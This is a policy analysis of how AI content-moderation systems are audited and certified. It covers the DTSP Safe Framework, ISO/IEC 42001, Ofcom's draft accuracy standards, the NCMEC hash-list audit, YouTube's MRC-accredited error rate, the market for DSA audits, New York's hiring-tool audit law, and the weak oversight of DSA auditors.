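The DTSP Safe Framework is more useful for finding gaps than for proving anything to outsiders. In February 2026, DTSP and eco, a German internet industry association, promoted it to hosting companies and firms that register domain names (eco, *Applying the DTSP Safe Framework to Hosting, Registries, and Registrars*, 2026). In its summary of the discussion, eco suggests that companies compare their existing procedures with the framework's five commitments and start with a "lightweight maturity self-assessment". A shared vocabulary also has some value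 because organisations have otherwise adopted their own, often clashing, versions, according to Tews's *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants a certificate can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, set objectives, measure its progress, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier then checks whether it does so. (Certifiers have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006.)

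ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI, whereas ISAE 3000 covers how an auditor works. It applies to any kind of AI in any industry, so it contains no rules about hate speech or appeals and no accuracy threshold for a classifier.

Suppose a platform sets an objective of catching 70 percent of bullying posts. It measures recall every month, finds that it catches only 55 percent, records the shortfall and draws up a plan to correct it. A certifier could reasonably conclude that the management system is working, even though the classifier misses its target. If the platform had never set an objective for recall, the certifier might ask why, but the company can largely choose what to measure.

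A reader should also check the scope on the certificate, because a company can certify the management of a single product or department. A certificate for its business software, for example, would not cover its social media platform.

### Britain's minimum standards of accuracy

Britain's Online Safety Act allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a platform or search engine to use accredited software against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Such an order can extend to private messages for child abuse material but only to public posts for terrorism. To be accredited, the software must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government published on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

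Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), published in May, scores the evidence that a developer submits but, despite its title, contains no accuracy figure. For each question, an assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. The questions are grouped under objectives, such as dataset quality, and the objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

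The score for an objective is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. The software needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each principle. It also needs an overall score of at least 60, but software that gets 60 for each principle always meets this requirement, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores.

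Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives five sample questions for the objective on performance metrics, covering overall performance, unusual cases, performance over time, the effect of different kinds of input, and confidence scores. A developer could score zero on overall performance, the question that makes the false positive rate mandatory, and still pass the objective, because perfect answers to the other four would give 20 points out of 25, or exactly 80%. The questions are only illustrations, and Ofcom could prevent this by requiring a minimum score on the overall performance question.

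Full marks on the question about overall performance would be hard to get, because the developer would need independent verification and statistically robust results from large, representative tests. But the draft doesn't limit how many errors those tests may find. A developer could thoroughly document that its software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless photos, and a messaging service that used it to scan a billion harmless photos a day would flag a million of them.

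Ofcom would still have to decide whether using the software was necessary and proportionate before ordering a platform to adopt it, which gives Ofcom a second chance to reject a tool with too many errors. The draft says that accreditation isn't an endorsement, although a vendor's customers may not appreciate the distinction.

If a company built its software without access to the training data or to the inputs and outputs, Ofcom can also exclude questions from the assessment that the company has a valid reason for being unable to answer, which can include questions about bias. This helps developers who can't lawfully view child abuse images, but it removes evidence about some of the errors an assessor would most want to know about.

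Testing products on the same secret data would allow a fairer comparison between them. Ofcom considered this option and examined how to obtain both illegal and harmless material, keep it up to date, and reduce the risk that developers had already trained on it. It rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). A practical argument for that decision is that few organisations may lawfully hold a large collection of child abuse images. Without a common test, however, two developers can both report a false positive rate of 0.1 percent from tests of very different difficulty.

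Even with published standards, Ofcom can't issue these orders until it sets up an accreditation scheme, according to its *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*. In May, it had not yet done so.

### Half a million files, each reviewed twice

The strongest audit of an actual product covered a list of hashes, the digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, shares its list with technology companies that choose to scan for child sexual abuse material. A mistake on the list could spread to every company that uses it.

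Concentrix (2024), an outsourcing company that also moderates content for large businesses, checked every file behind the list at the time: 325,885 videos and 213,037 images. Two moderators independently compared each file with the US federal definition of child pornography. They found 59 exceptions among 538,922 files, or about one in 9,100:

- 50 files didn't meet the definition.
- Five were cartoons or anime that didn't meet it either.
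- Two videos were damaged and wouldn't play.
- Two files showed sexual content, but the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child.

NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. Concentrix reviewed the whole list, so the result has no sampling error, but it could still contain errors of judgment. Nine moderators made almost 1.08 million reviews between 16 October and 8 December 2023, while spending 40 to 65 percent of their working week on review. Assuming eight-hour days, they had roughly four to six seconds per review, and most of the files were videos.

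A moderator can probably recognise much of this material at a glance, and two reviews catch more mistakes than one. But a few seconds seems short for judging whether someone in a video is 17 or 19. The audit found only two files of uncertain age in more than half a million, which may mean that NCMEC had listed only clear cases or that the moderators didn't spend long on the difficult ones. Knowing how often Concentrix's two reviewers disagreed would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but its letter doesn't include that figure.

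NCMEC chose the auditor after a competitive process. The moderators worked at NCMEC's premises, which is hard to avoid because almost nobody may lawfully copy child sexual abuse images. They used NCMEC's review system and protocols, according to its *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*. Concentrix reports that NCMEC didn't intervene once the audit began.

The audit measured only the precision of the list. It didn't measure how much known abuse material is missing from the list, and it didn't test the matching software. A harmless photo can happen to have a fingerprint close to one on the list, so even a perfectly accurate list can produce false matches on a platform with billions of uploads.

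### YouTube's audited error rate

Advertisers don't want their adverts beside terrorist videos, so some platforms publish figures on how often that happens. The Media Rating Council, a US industry body that sets standards for measuring audiences, accredits such figures and the systems behind them. The council engages the auditor itself, whereas under the DSA the platform chooses and engages its own auditor.

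In May 2026, Ivie (2026), the council's chief executive, wrote to Google that the council had renewed YouTube's accreditation and extended it to the advert controls on Shorts, its short videos. The accreditation includes YouTube's "advertiser safety error rate", which Google defines as

views of adverts on unsafe videos ÷ all views of adverts

Google randomly samples 1,000 advert views each day, five days a week, and trained people review the video shown with each advert. It then averages the results over 60 sampling days, or 60,000 views. PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts gets its first MRC brand safety accreditation* (2026) reports that Google has taken a separate daily sample of 1,000 views from Shorts since the accreditation expanded to include it. The published rate is "under 1%", and Google reports that it has stayed below 1% for the past 12 months.

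Google puts the margin of error at 5 to 10 percent of the measured rate. For a simple random sample of 60,000, a 10 percent margin corresponds to an error rate of about 0.6 percent, and an 8 percent margin to a rate of 1 percent. If Google's 10 percent figure is right, the rate on the original sample was probably between 0.6 and 1 percent. The 5 percent margin doesn't fit any rate below 1 percent.

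This is one of the few audited moderation figures that depend on people looking at actual content. EY's 2022 opinion on Meta's prevalence figures gave no assurance over how Meta labelled posts, for example. But YouTube's error rate answers an advertiser's question, and a user might want to know something else:

- An unsafe video without adverts can stay on YouTube without affecting the rate. YouTube's rules on what people may post are outside the accreditation.
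- If software wrongly stops a harmless video from earning money, the rate doesn't rise. YouTube could even lower it by refusing adverts on far more videos.
- Google can't count videos that have since become private or disappeared. It considers the effect insignificant, but the worst videos may also be the likeliest to disappear.

A company can also withdraw from an accreditation, as Meta did in 2025. That June, the Media Rating Council extended Meta's accreditation to the main feeds of Facebook and Instagram (*Meta Content-Level Brand Safety Accreditation*, 2025). In September, Meta told the council that it would withdraw from the annual audits, and the council revoked the accreditation (MediaPost, *Meta Loses MRC Accreditation For Instagram, Facebook Feeds*). A Meta spokesperson said the company was more focused on third-party and suitability metrics. A campaigner quoted in the article suspected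 that Meta saw the audit as an unnecessary expense and perhaps a liability.

Besides its decision on Meta, the council withdrew accreditation from the advertising technology firm GumGum and denied Snap initial accreditation after both stopped their audits, according to Thomas in Daily Research News Online. Advertisers learn when a company drops out, but not whether it left because it expected a bad result.

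### Open-source software and open models

A smaller company may have no records worth auditing. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in 2025, offers free software that can help. Its tools include Osprey, a rules engine that Discord built to investigate and act on abuse, and Coop, a console where people review posts. Anyone can inspect the code, but each company writes its own rules and can keep them secret.

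A company can combine such tools with an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. In October 2025, OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, that applies a company's own written policy. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. In independent tests, open models were about as consistent as human moderators on Bluesky posts but handled reclaimed slurs poorly.

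The main benefit for an auditor is being able to repeat old decisions. Suppose a platform removed a post in March and the auditor arrives in November. The auditor can run the decision again if the platform kept the post, the policy version, the exact model file, the settings and the threshold. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the March version may no longer exist. The auditor can also run 5,000 old posts through two versions of the policy to see which decisions a change of wording affected.

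A repeated test may not give identical results, because language models often generate words with some randomness and their outputs can vary slightly with the hardware. A careful auditor would test each post several times and report how often the verdict changed.

A repeatable decision can still be wrong. A model that misses a Kiswahili insult will probably miss it again in a rerun. If the software logs only the posts it flagged, the auditor can estimate precision but not recall. The platform also needs to keep at least a random sample of the posts it left up, with their scores, though privacy law may limit how long it can do so. Even if the software is open, the company may be using a different version from the one it shows the auditor, so the auditor has to compare some live decisions with the reruns.

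### Would anyone notice a failure in Kiswahili?

A classifier might catch 80 percent of violations in all other languages but only 20 percent in Kiswahili. If Kiswahili accounts for 2 percent of all violations, overall recall is 78.8 percent, only 1.2 percentage points lower than if the classifier worked equally well in Kiswahili.

| Offer | Would it reveal the failure? | Could the company do well anyway? |
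|---|---|---|
| Safe Framework | Only if the company or assessor measures misses by language | Yes, with a high maturity rating |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the company measures recall by language | Yes, with a certificate |
| British accreditation | Probably, if the developer lists Kiswahili as a supported language | Yes, under the draft scoring |
| Audit of a hash list | No, it doesn't examine the classifier | Yes |
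| Media Rating Council | Not through a platform-wide error rate | Yes |
| Open tools and models | Only if somebody labels a sample of Kiswahili posts | They certify nothing |

The British scheme comes closest because its sample questions cover languages. Software that uses machine learning can get full marks on the question about unusual cases only if it performs consistently across languages. Our classifier would fall well short, but the draft gives 1 point to software with a significant drop in performance if the developer documents it. With full marks on the other four questions, the developer would score 21 out of 25, or 84%, and pass the objective. Ofcom could still accredit the software, even with evidence of the failure in its files. A developer could also list only English as a supported language, which would at least warn a platform not to rely on the software for Kiswahili.

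The Media Rating Council's letters sometimes contain a similar warning. Its accreditation of Meta covered 37 languages for adverts within Facebook videos, but only English and Spanish for the feeds. Kiswahili was on neither list. The accreditation announced in January for Zefr, a company that labels YouTube videos for advertisers, covers only English-language videos (Ivie, 2026). A buyer can learn from the letter, but not from the word "accredited" alone, what wasn't checked.

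YouTube's letter doesn't list any languages, and its overall error rate could easily hide a failure in one of them. Suppose 2 percent of advert views are on Kiswahili videos, and 10 percent of those views are on unsafe videos. If the rate is 0.5 percent in all other languages, the overall rate is 0.69 percent, which is under 1 percent. Google's sample of 60,000 would include about 1,200 Kiswahili views, enough to measure the Kiswahili rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. In that case, Google could expose the failure by publishing the rate for each language, without collecting more data.

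To find such a failure, a company can combine several of these options. It can make recall in each language an objective in its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, log a random sample of the posts it leaves up, and pay fluent speakers to label them. The certifier would then have to ask about recall in Kiswahili, because the company had promised to measure it.

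## Who sells AI audits, and who buys them?

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 compulsory DSA audits. Outside the DSA, the sellers are more varied and most buyers can choose whether to pay for an audit. How thoroughly auditors investigate depends largely on what the buyer needs from the report, and many buyers need little more than a report from a recognised auditor.

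### The sellers

The accounting firms sell a standard product. KPMG's (2025) report on Amazon's shop contains almost 90 pages of conclusions and test procedures for individual obligations, followed by the template prescribed by the audit regulation and the contract between the two companies. A firm that has written one such report can reuse much of its structure for the next client. Zornetta questions whether these firms know enough about moderation, which has little in common with financial accounting. Since a platform may hire several firms, an accounting firm could work with a university lab that tests the classifiers, as long as each is independent.

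Consultancies and specialist companies also compete for AI audits. FTI Consulting (2024) audited X in 2024 with a team from its forensic and litigation arm, which usually handles investigations and legal disputes. Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia, also sells software for managing AI risks. KPMG, which competes with both firms, found it unclear which standard either had used to reach reasonable assurance, although FTI's report does refer to the standards of an IT auditors' association.

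Certification bodies sell certificates for management systems under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The certificates are easy to compare because they all refer to the same published requirements.

Some companies sell both moderation and assessments of it. Concentrix moderates content for large businesses and also checked NCMEC's list of child-abuse images. Tremau, a French company, sells moderation software and advice on complying with the DSA. These firms know how reviewers work and where software fails, but a platform may be reluctant to show its systems to a company that wants to sell it a replacement.

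Non-profit groups such as METR and Transluce test the most advanced AI models. They mostly study what a model can do or how it behaves, and rarely whether a platform removed the right posts.

### Who audited whom

Published counts differ by one on how many first-round DSA audits the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out. DSA Observatory counts 17 of 19, while Zornetta counts 16 (nine by EY, four by Deloitte and three by KPMG). The audit reports support the higher figure, because the EY clients Zornetta lists (Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Pinterest and Snapchat) had ten audited services between them rather than nine.

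| Firm | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 (Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, five Google services) | at least 10 |
| Deloitte | 4 (Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando) | at least 5 |
| KPMG | 3 (AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok) | at least 2 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 (X) | at least 1 (Pornhub) |
| Holistic AI | 1 (Wikipedia) | at least 1 (Wikipedia) |
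| BDO | none | at least 1 (X) |

The second-round figures follow mostly from the first, because only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Deloitte also gained the fashion retailer Shein, according to Shein's DSA page. Even if AliExpress and every other newcomer chose a smaller firm, the three accounting firms would still have done 17 of the 23 published audits, or 74 percent, down from 89 percent the year before.

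These are shares of audits, not fees, and they overstate the number of separate decisions to hire EY because Google appointed it for all five of its services. The first 19 services belonged to 13 companies. Five of those companies (38 percent) chose EY, which did 53 percent of the audits.

A platform that wants to change firms has few to choose from. An auditor needs expertise in risk management, the technology and the harms the DSA covers, and it can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. A large accounting firm that advised a platform on its reporting system last spring therefore can't audit that platform this year.

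The third round is still incomplete, so it is too early for a new count, though Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting audited Pornhub again. The market will grow because ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit are joining the platforms that must buy audits, and because the audits now cover more. For example, seven platforms have signed the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, and Compact expects all seven to have their commitments audited in the 2026 reports, up from five the year before.

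### Does a legal duty reward a searching audit?

A platform that buys a DSA audit needs an eligible firm to report on every obligation by the deadline. It doesn't need a positive opinion, because a negative one carries no penalty by itself and nearly every platform gets one. A more thorough audit costs more and gives the platform more recommendations to answer within a month. It can also give the Commission evidence, as happened when the Commission quoted FTI's criticism of X's advert archive.

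A less rigorous audit meets the duty to be audited just as well. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms popular with influencers for compliance with Article 26(2), which requires platforms to let users declare that a post contains advertising. The auditors interpreted this requirement differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, but all eight platforms passed.

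According to KPMG, some auditors in the second round gave positive conclusions while commenting that the platform's transparency report lacked the accuracy and error rates that Article 15(1) requires. A platform has little reason to pay someone to check these figures if its report can pass an audit without them.

A company does have a financial reason to want a better audit. If its turnover is €10 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so an audit that cut the risk of that fine by one percentage point would be worth €6 million. But the company could get the same warning from a private review that it never has to publish. The compulsory audit is one of the worst places to discover a serious fault, because both the public and the Commission can read about it.

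Platforms don't always drop auditors who criticise them. Nearly all of the first-round reports contained negative conclusions, yet 17 of the 19 services kept their auditor. Pornhub also kept FTI after a critical report. X's change of auditor stands out partly because it was unusual. However, keeping the same firm also spares a platform from having to explain its systems for meeting some 70 obligations to a new one, and most of the criticism concerned faults that a platform could fix without changing how it moderates.

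The legal duty to be audited also excludes platforms below the 45-million-user threshold. Zornetta points out that these smaller platforms must publish many of the same figures without an audit. They often have fewer staff to get the figures right.

### Buyers without a legal duty

Business customers choosing moderation software usually need a document for the purchasing file, and a certificate is enough. Vendors therefore have a reason to buy the cheapest certificate their customers recognise. A customer with more at stake can ask the vendor to run the software on a few thousand of the customer's own posts, then compare the results with labels the vendor hasn't seen. For a forum whose members write in Kiswahili, this test would be far more informative than an ISO certificate.

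Advertisers need a figure they can compare between platforms, and they can move their money if they dislike it. Their demand has produced more checking of content than most other kinds of demand, as with YouTube's daily samples. But advertisers care about the videos next to their adverts and have no particular reason to pay for a count of wrongful removals. Their influence is also limited. Meta left the Media Rating Council's audits in 2025 and kept selling adverts.

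An insurer loses money if it relies on a poor audit, so it has more reason than any other buyer to want a thorough one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up launched in 2025, has AI products audited against its own standard and then arranges insurance for them. In content moderation, however, many of the losses fall on people who can't claim for them. If a classifier deletes a shopkeeper's account by mistake, the shopkeeper loses customers, but the platform may owe nothing, in which case an insurer would have no reason to care about the error.

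Investors buying a stake in a platform want to know whether a fine or an advertiser boycott is coming, so a frank report serves them best. The company will want to keep that report confidential, so the public gets little from it.

Some companies buy audits to improve their own reputation. They want a conclusion they can publish, as Meta did after EY's 2022 opinion. Few readers check the scope and exclusions, so a narrow audit may help a company's reputation almost as much as a broad one. The auditor benefits from the publicity too. Holistic AI announced its Wikipedia audit in a press release in which it also presented itself as helping other very large platforms manage their risks.

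### How big is the market?

The British government has published the most careful estimate, though it covers much more than moderation. Its November 2024 study of the AI assurance industry counted about 524 firms in the United Kingdom that supply tools or services for measuring and checking AI systems, of which only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The industry employed roughly 12,600 people and contributed about £1 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on supplies). That figure includes software, advice and testing for banks and hospitals, so it does not measure spending on audits, let alone on audits of moderation.

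The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, lists three weaknesses in this industry. Buyers have trouble judging the quality of assurance services, too few people have the right mix of skills, and assessors often can't get the information they need from the companies they assess. The roadmap's first steps include a code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new methods. The government considered accrediting assurance firms but judged it too early, because accreditation needs agreed standards. In the meantime, careful firms have no easy way to prove that their reports are worth a higher price.

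### New York's experiment with hiring tools

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue that a new law could create a good market for AI audits. They want the law to require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. They expect that as the public comes to appreciate audits more, further mandates and better AI will follow. New York City has tried a version of this for hiring software, requiring audits that use a standard calculation but providing very little oversight.

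New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 80 of 200 men (40 percent) and 60 of 200 women (30 percent), the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure.

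For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that candidates are supposed to get. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. The study's title refers to the resulting problem that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

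Auditors told researchers that some employers had paid for audits and then, on their lawyers' advice, not published the results. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so an employer that publishes 0.75 may be giving a rejected candidate evidence against it. The fine for not publishing starts at no more than $500. It can rise to $1,500 for each further day, or over half a million dollars in a year, but only if somebody enforces it.

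New York City hardly enforced its law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received just two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

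The DSA avoids the worst of these problems. The Commission publishes a list of the companies it covers, so Facebook can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. The list also makes a missing report easy to notice, as with Temu and XNXX in 2025. The maximum fine is large enough to matter even to companies as big as those on the list.

Fear of publishing bad results also affects content moderation audits. A platform that measured a false positive rate of 5 percent on Arabic posts and 0.3 percent on English ones would have good reason to keep the figures private, and a contracted auditor has little reason to insist on measuring them unless the law requires it. New York's law is stricter than the DSA in one respect, because it requires every audit to include a published result for each group, while a DSA auditor can finish the job without publishing any error rate it measured itself.

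However, copying the impact ratio would be a mistake. If a platform removes 2 percent of posts in one language and 1 percent in another, the first language may have more spam. A useful law for moderation would have to require auditors to measure error rates, which means paying fluent speakers to label a sample of posts. That is considerably more expensive than dividing one selection rate by another.

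### The companies behind the chatbots

Audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models are at an earlier stage, and most still depend on the developer's consent. For some years, developers have let groups such as METR test models for dangerous abilities, often shortly before release. These tests can be technically demanding, but they usually cover one model and a few risks. They rarely show whether the company follows its own safety rules from month to month, which is closer to what an auditor checks.

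Two new bodies are working on standards for AI audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It works on standards and policy for auditors and doesn't plan to sell audits itself. Its founding paper on frontier AI auditing proposes four levels of assurance. They range from audits done in limited time that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that should be able to detect deliberate deception, so that even rival governments could rely on them. The AI Evaluator Forum brings together independent testing groups, including METR and Transluce. Its first standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent, covering access to the model, the evaluator's freedom from the developer's control, and what the evaluator may publish.

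Demand is weaker than supply in this market too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to independent evaluations of the riskiest models, unless an exception applies, such as being unable to find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI will soon have to buy a DSA audit of ChatGPT, though. The auditor will have to check, among other things, how OpenAI handles reports of illegal content and assesses risks to users in the EU. METR's tests for dangerous abilities will remain a separate arrangement between METR and OpenAI.

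## Who audits the auditors?

Nobody routinely inspects the firms that audit platforms under the DSA. The European Commission reads their reports and can question the firms, but no public body licenses them, reviews a sample of their working papers each year or disciplines them for careless work. Auditors of large companies' accounts are subject to all three in Britain, the EU and the United States.

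An audit can be too lenient even when nobody lies. The platform chooses the audit firm, negotiates the contract, and usually suggests whom to interview. It also writes the description of its controls that the auditor uses to plan the tests. It may redact confidential passages before publishing the report, and it can hire a different firm the next year, as X did. Readers get the conclusions and short descriptions of the tests, but not the interview notes, samples or screenshots behind them. According to the DSA Observatory, researchers have consistently found it hard to tell from the reports how auditors worked and what evidence they relied on.

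None of this proves that any auditor has softened a conclusion, but nobody outside is in a position to check.

### What auditors reported about their own trade

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of people who audit AI systems. The researchers catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in such audits or closely related work, interviewed leaders in the field, and collected 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit.

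Auditors mostly lacked power over the companies they audited. Of the 43 auditors who described their unmet needs, 65 percent couldn't get the company to commit to fixing problems by a set date, and 37 percent couldn't publish a report. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company never made.

Auditors hired by the company didn't seem to have much better access than independent ones. Among contracted auditors, 58 percent lacked data or technical access they needed, compared with 50 percent of independent auditors and none of the company's own staff. The survey included only 16 contracted and 11 independent auditors, so the difference between 58 and 50 percent isn't meaningful, but one would have expected contracted auditors to have much better access.

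Auditors also disclosed very little. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, explained why she couldn't insist on disclosure: "[Clients] simply won't hire me." Yet everyone named as "best in class" by more than one respondent had published at least one audit.

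The survey predates the first DSA audits, and 90 of the 152 responses came from the United States. Its six recommendations have since fared unevenly:

| Recommendation | Has it become law? |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clear standards | Partly. The DSA and New York City's hiring law require audits, but only New York prescribes a calculation |
| Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Partly. DSA statements of reasons must disclose automated decisions, and New York employers must notify candidates |
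| Publish key findings for peer review | Partly. Both laws require publication, but not of the underlying evidence |
| Consider real-world harm, with standard incident reports | Partly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires reports of critical safety incidents, which don't include wrongful removals |
| Involve the people most likely to suffer harm | Hardly. The DSA's preamble encourages platforms to do so in their risk assessments |
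| Evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them | Not for moderation. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities vet the bodies that certify some high-risk systems |

The last recommendation, accreditation of auditors, came more from the researchers than from their respondents. Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted mandatory audits of at least high-stakes systems, but 75 people ranked accreditation last among the regulatory options.

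### Four safeguards in the DSA

Article 37 sets conditions on who may carry out a DSA audit. Four of them are meant to keep the auditor independent and competent.

In the 12 months before a DSA audit, the audit firm must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters it audits, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The rule doesn't restrict unrelated work, such as tax advice, or financial audits. EY audits the accounts of Alphabet, Apple and Meta, and Deloitte audits those of Microsoft, which owns Bing and LinkedIn. A dispute over a DSA audit could therefore harm the firm's long-standing financial audit contract with the same client. The overlap is probably innocent, since US rules already restrict the consulting that a company's financial auditor may sell it, which makes that firm unusually likely to pass the DSA's test.

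Under the DSA, no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The first audits covered a period that began in August 2023, so the limit can't force any firm out until about 2033. The limit addresses the risk that an auditor grows too comfortable with a client, but not the risk that a client replaces an auditor whose findings it dislikes, and the DSA sets no minimum term. By contrast, EU law on financial audits lets a company dismiss its auditor mid-term only on proper grounds, which don't include a disagreement over accounting.

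An auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result, but the prospect of further work can have much the same effect as a bonus for a favourable report. Suppose an audit earns the firm €1 million a year and it could keep the client for nine more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the client immediately by 10 percentage points would cost the firm an expected €900,000 in fees.

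**Expertise.** The auditor needs "proven expertise" in risk management, technical competence and professional ethics, but the law doesn't establish an examination or a register. The platform that hires the firm checks its qualifications, using evidence the firm supplies.

Enforcement is weak mainly because Article 37 places the duty on the platform, not the auditor. The Commission could fine a platform that hired an unsuitable auditor. It can also demand information from the auditor, and can fine the audit firm up to 1 percent of its turnover for incorrect or misleading answers. However, that penalty doesn't cover a firm that tests almost nothing but discloses this. The Commission doesn't appear to have penalised anyone over an auditor's independence or competence in the first three audit rounds.

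Professional bodies can discipline accountants for poor work of any kind. FTI Consulting and Holistic AI aren't accounting firms, so even this safeguard is missing or weaker for them.

### Fourteen months for a redacted report

A member of the public who wants to check an auditor's work could start with the documents the auditor examined. On 26 September 2023, one journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk assessment report, which it had received 12 days earlier. The Commission refused that November and again in June 2024. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed.

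The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) found maladministration in the refusal. It also considered the Commission's argument that public reactions to a risk assessment "may cause interferences with the work of the auditors" who were still analysing it.

The Ombudsman wasn't convinced. Platforms may publish their risk assessments before the legal deadline, and several have. The Commission had published details of its investigation into X while FTI's audit was under way. An auditor who is supposed to withstand pressure from a client worth millions also seems unlikely to need protection from public scrutiny. An outsider might have pointed out a risk the auditor had missed.

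The review the Ombudsman recommended would include the parts X had blacked out. The journalist considered those redactions excessive. The Commission has said that it checks platforms' redactions, but it hadn't shared its assessment of these, so nobody else could review it. The Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding, and this one concerns a platform's risk assessment, not the audit report or the auditor's files, which are harder to obtain because they normally stay with the auditor.

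### What regulators find in financial audits

Financial auditing has the same basic conflict, since companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Most rich countries responded to a series of accounting scandals by setting up public regulators that inspect audit firms. Britain's is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), whose inspectors read the files from a selection of finished audits and judge whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

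Inspections regularly lead to enforcement. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that staff opened 44 cases for preliminary enquiries in the year to March 2026. Sixteen came from other teams at the regulator, mostly from inspections. The FRC opened seven full investigations that year, resolved eleven cases and imposed £18.2 million in financial sanctions before discounts. Its investigators can demand audit files, emails and chat messages. In one case, a firm deleted some of the audit team's emails, possibly a large number, after the investigation began.

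The British arms of all four accounting firms known to have done DSA audits have recently been sanctioned over financial audits. KPMG's sanction concerned the clothing retailer N Brown, and EY's concerned the furniture seller Made.com (FRC, *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle*, 2026). Deloitte was fined £6.05 million for lapses in five years of audits of the transport group Go-Ahead (Umesh, *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses*, 2026). The regulator, the FRC, found "numerous and pervasive breaches" in BDO's audit of the construction company NMCN, many of them failures to obtain enough evidence (FRC, *Sanctions against BDO LLP and Geraint Jones*, 2026).

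These cases come from a few audits among thousands, and any regulator that examines audits will find some failures, so they don't show that the same firms' DSA audits are bad. But the lack of a comparable record of failures in DSA audits is a poor reason to trust them more, because nobody has examined them in the same way.

Critics of the DSA audits most readily cite the £6.5 million fine BDO received in November 2025, which had nothing to do with X. A senior manager at the British firm had created false audit evidence between 2015 and 2019 and pasted partners' electronic signatures into reports they hadn't approved. FRC (2025) found that one partner had failed to supervise 21 of the audits the manager worked on and another had failed to supervise 13. BDO had responded inadequately to internal warnings about the manager's honesty.

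A 10 percent discount for settling reduced the fine to £5.85 million. The two partners also paid fines and accepted six- and three-year bans on audit work. BDO must try to repay the fees for audits with unauthorised reports. It must also report to the regulator every six months for two years on its new controls, which include using information from Britain's public company register to confirm the signatures on its audit reports.

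This is weaker evidence for inspection than it first appears. The fraud lasted for years under a regulator that already inspected audits. BDO investigated it at length after the manager left in December 2019 and sent its findings to the FRC in February 2021. The FRC's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) does not credit an inspector with discovering it. But inspectors have since repeatedly found that weak quality control, the kind of weakness that lets a fraud go unnoticed, contributed to poor BDO audits.

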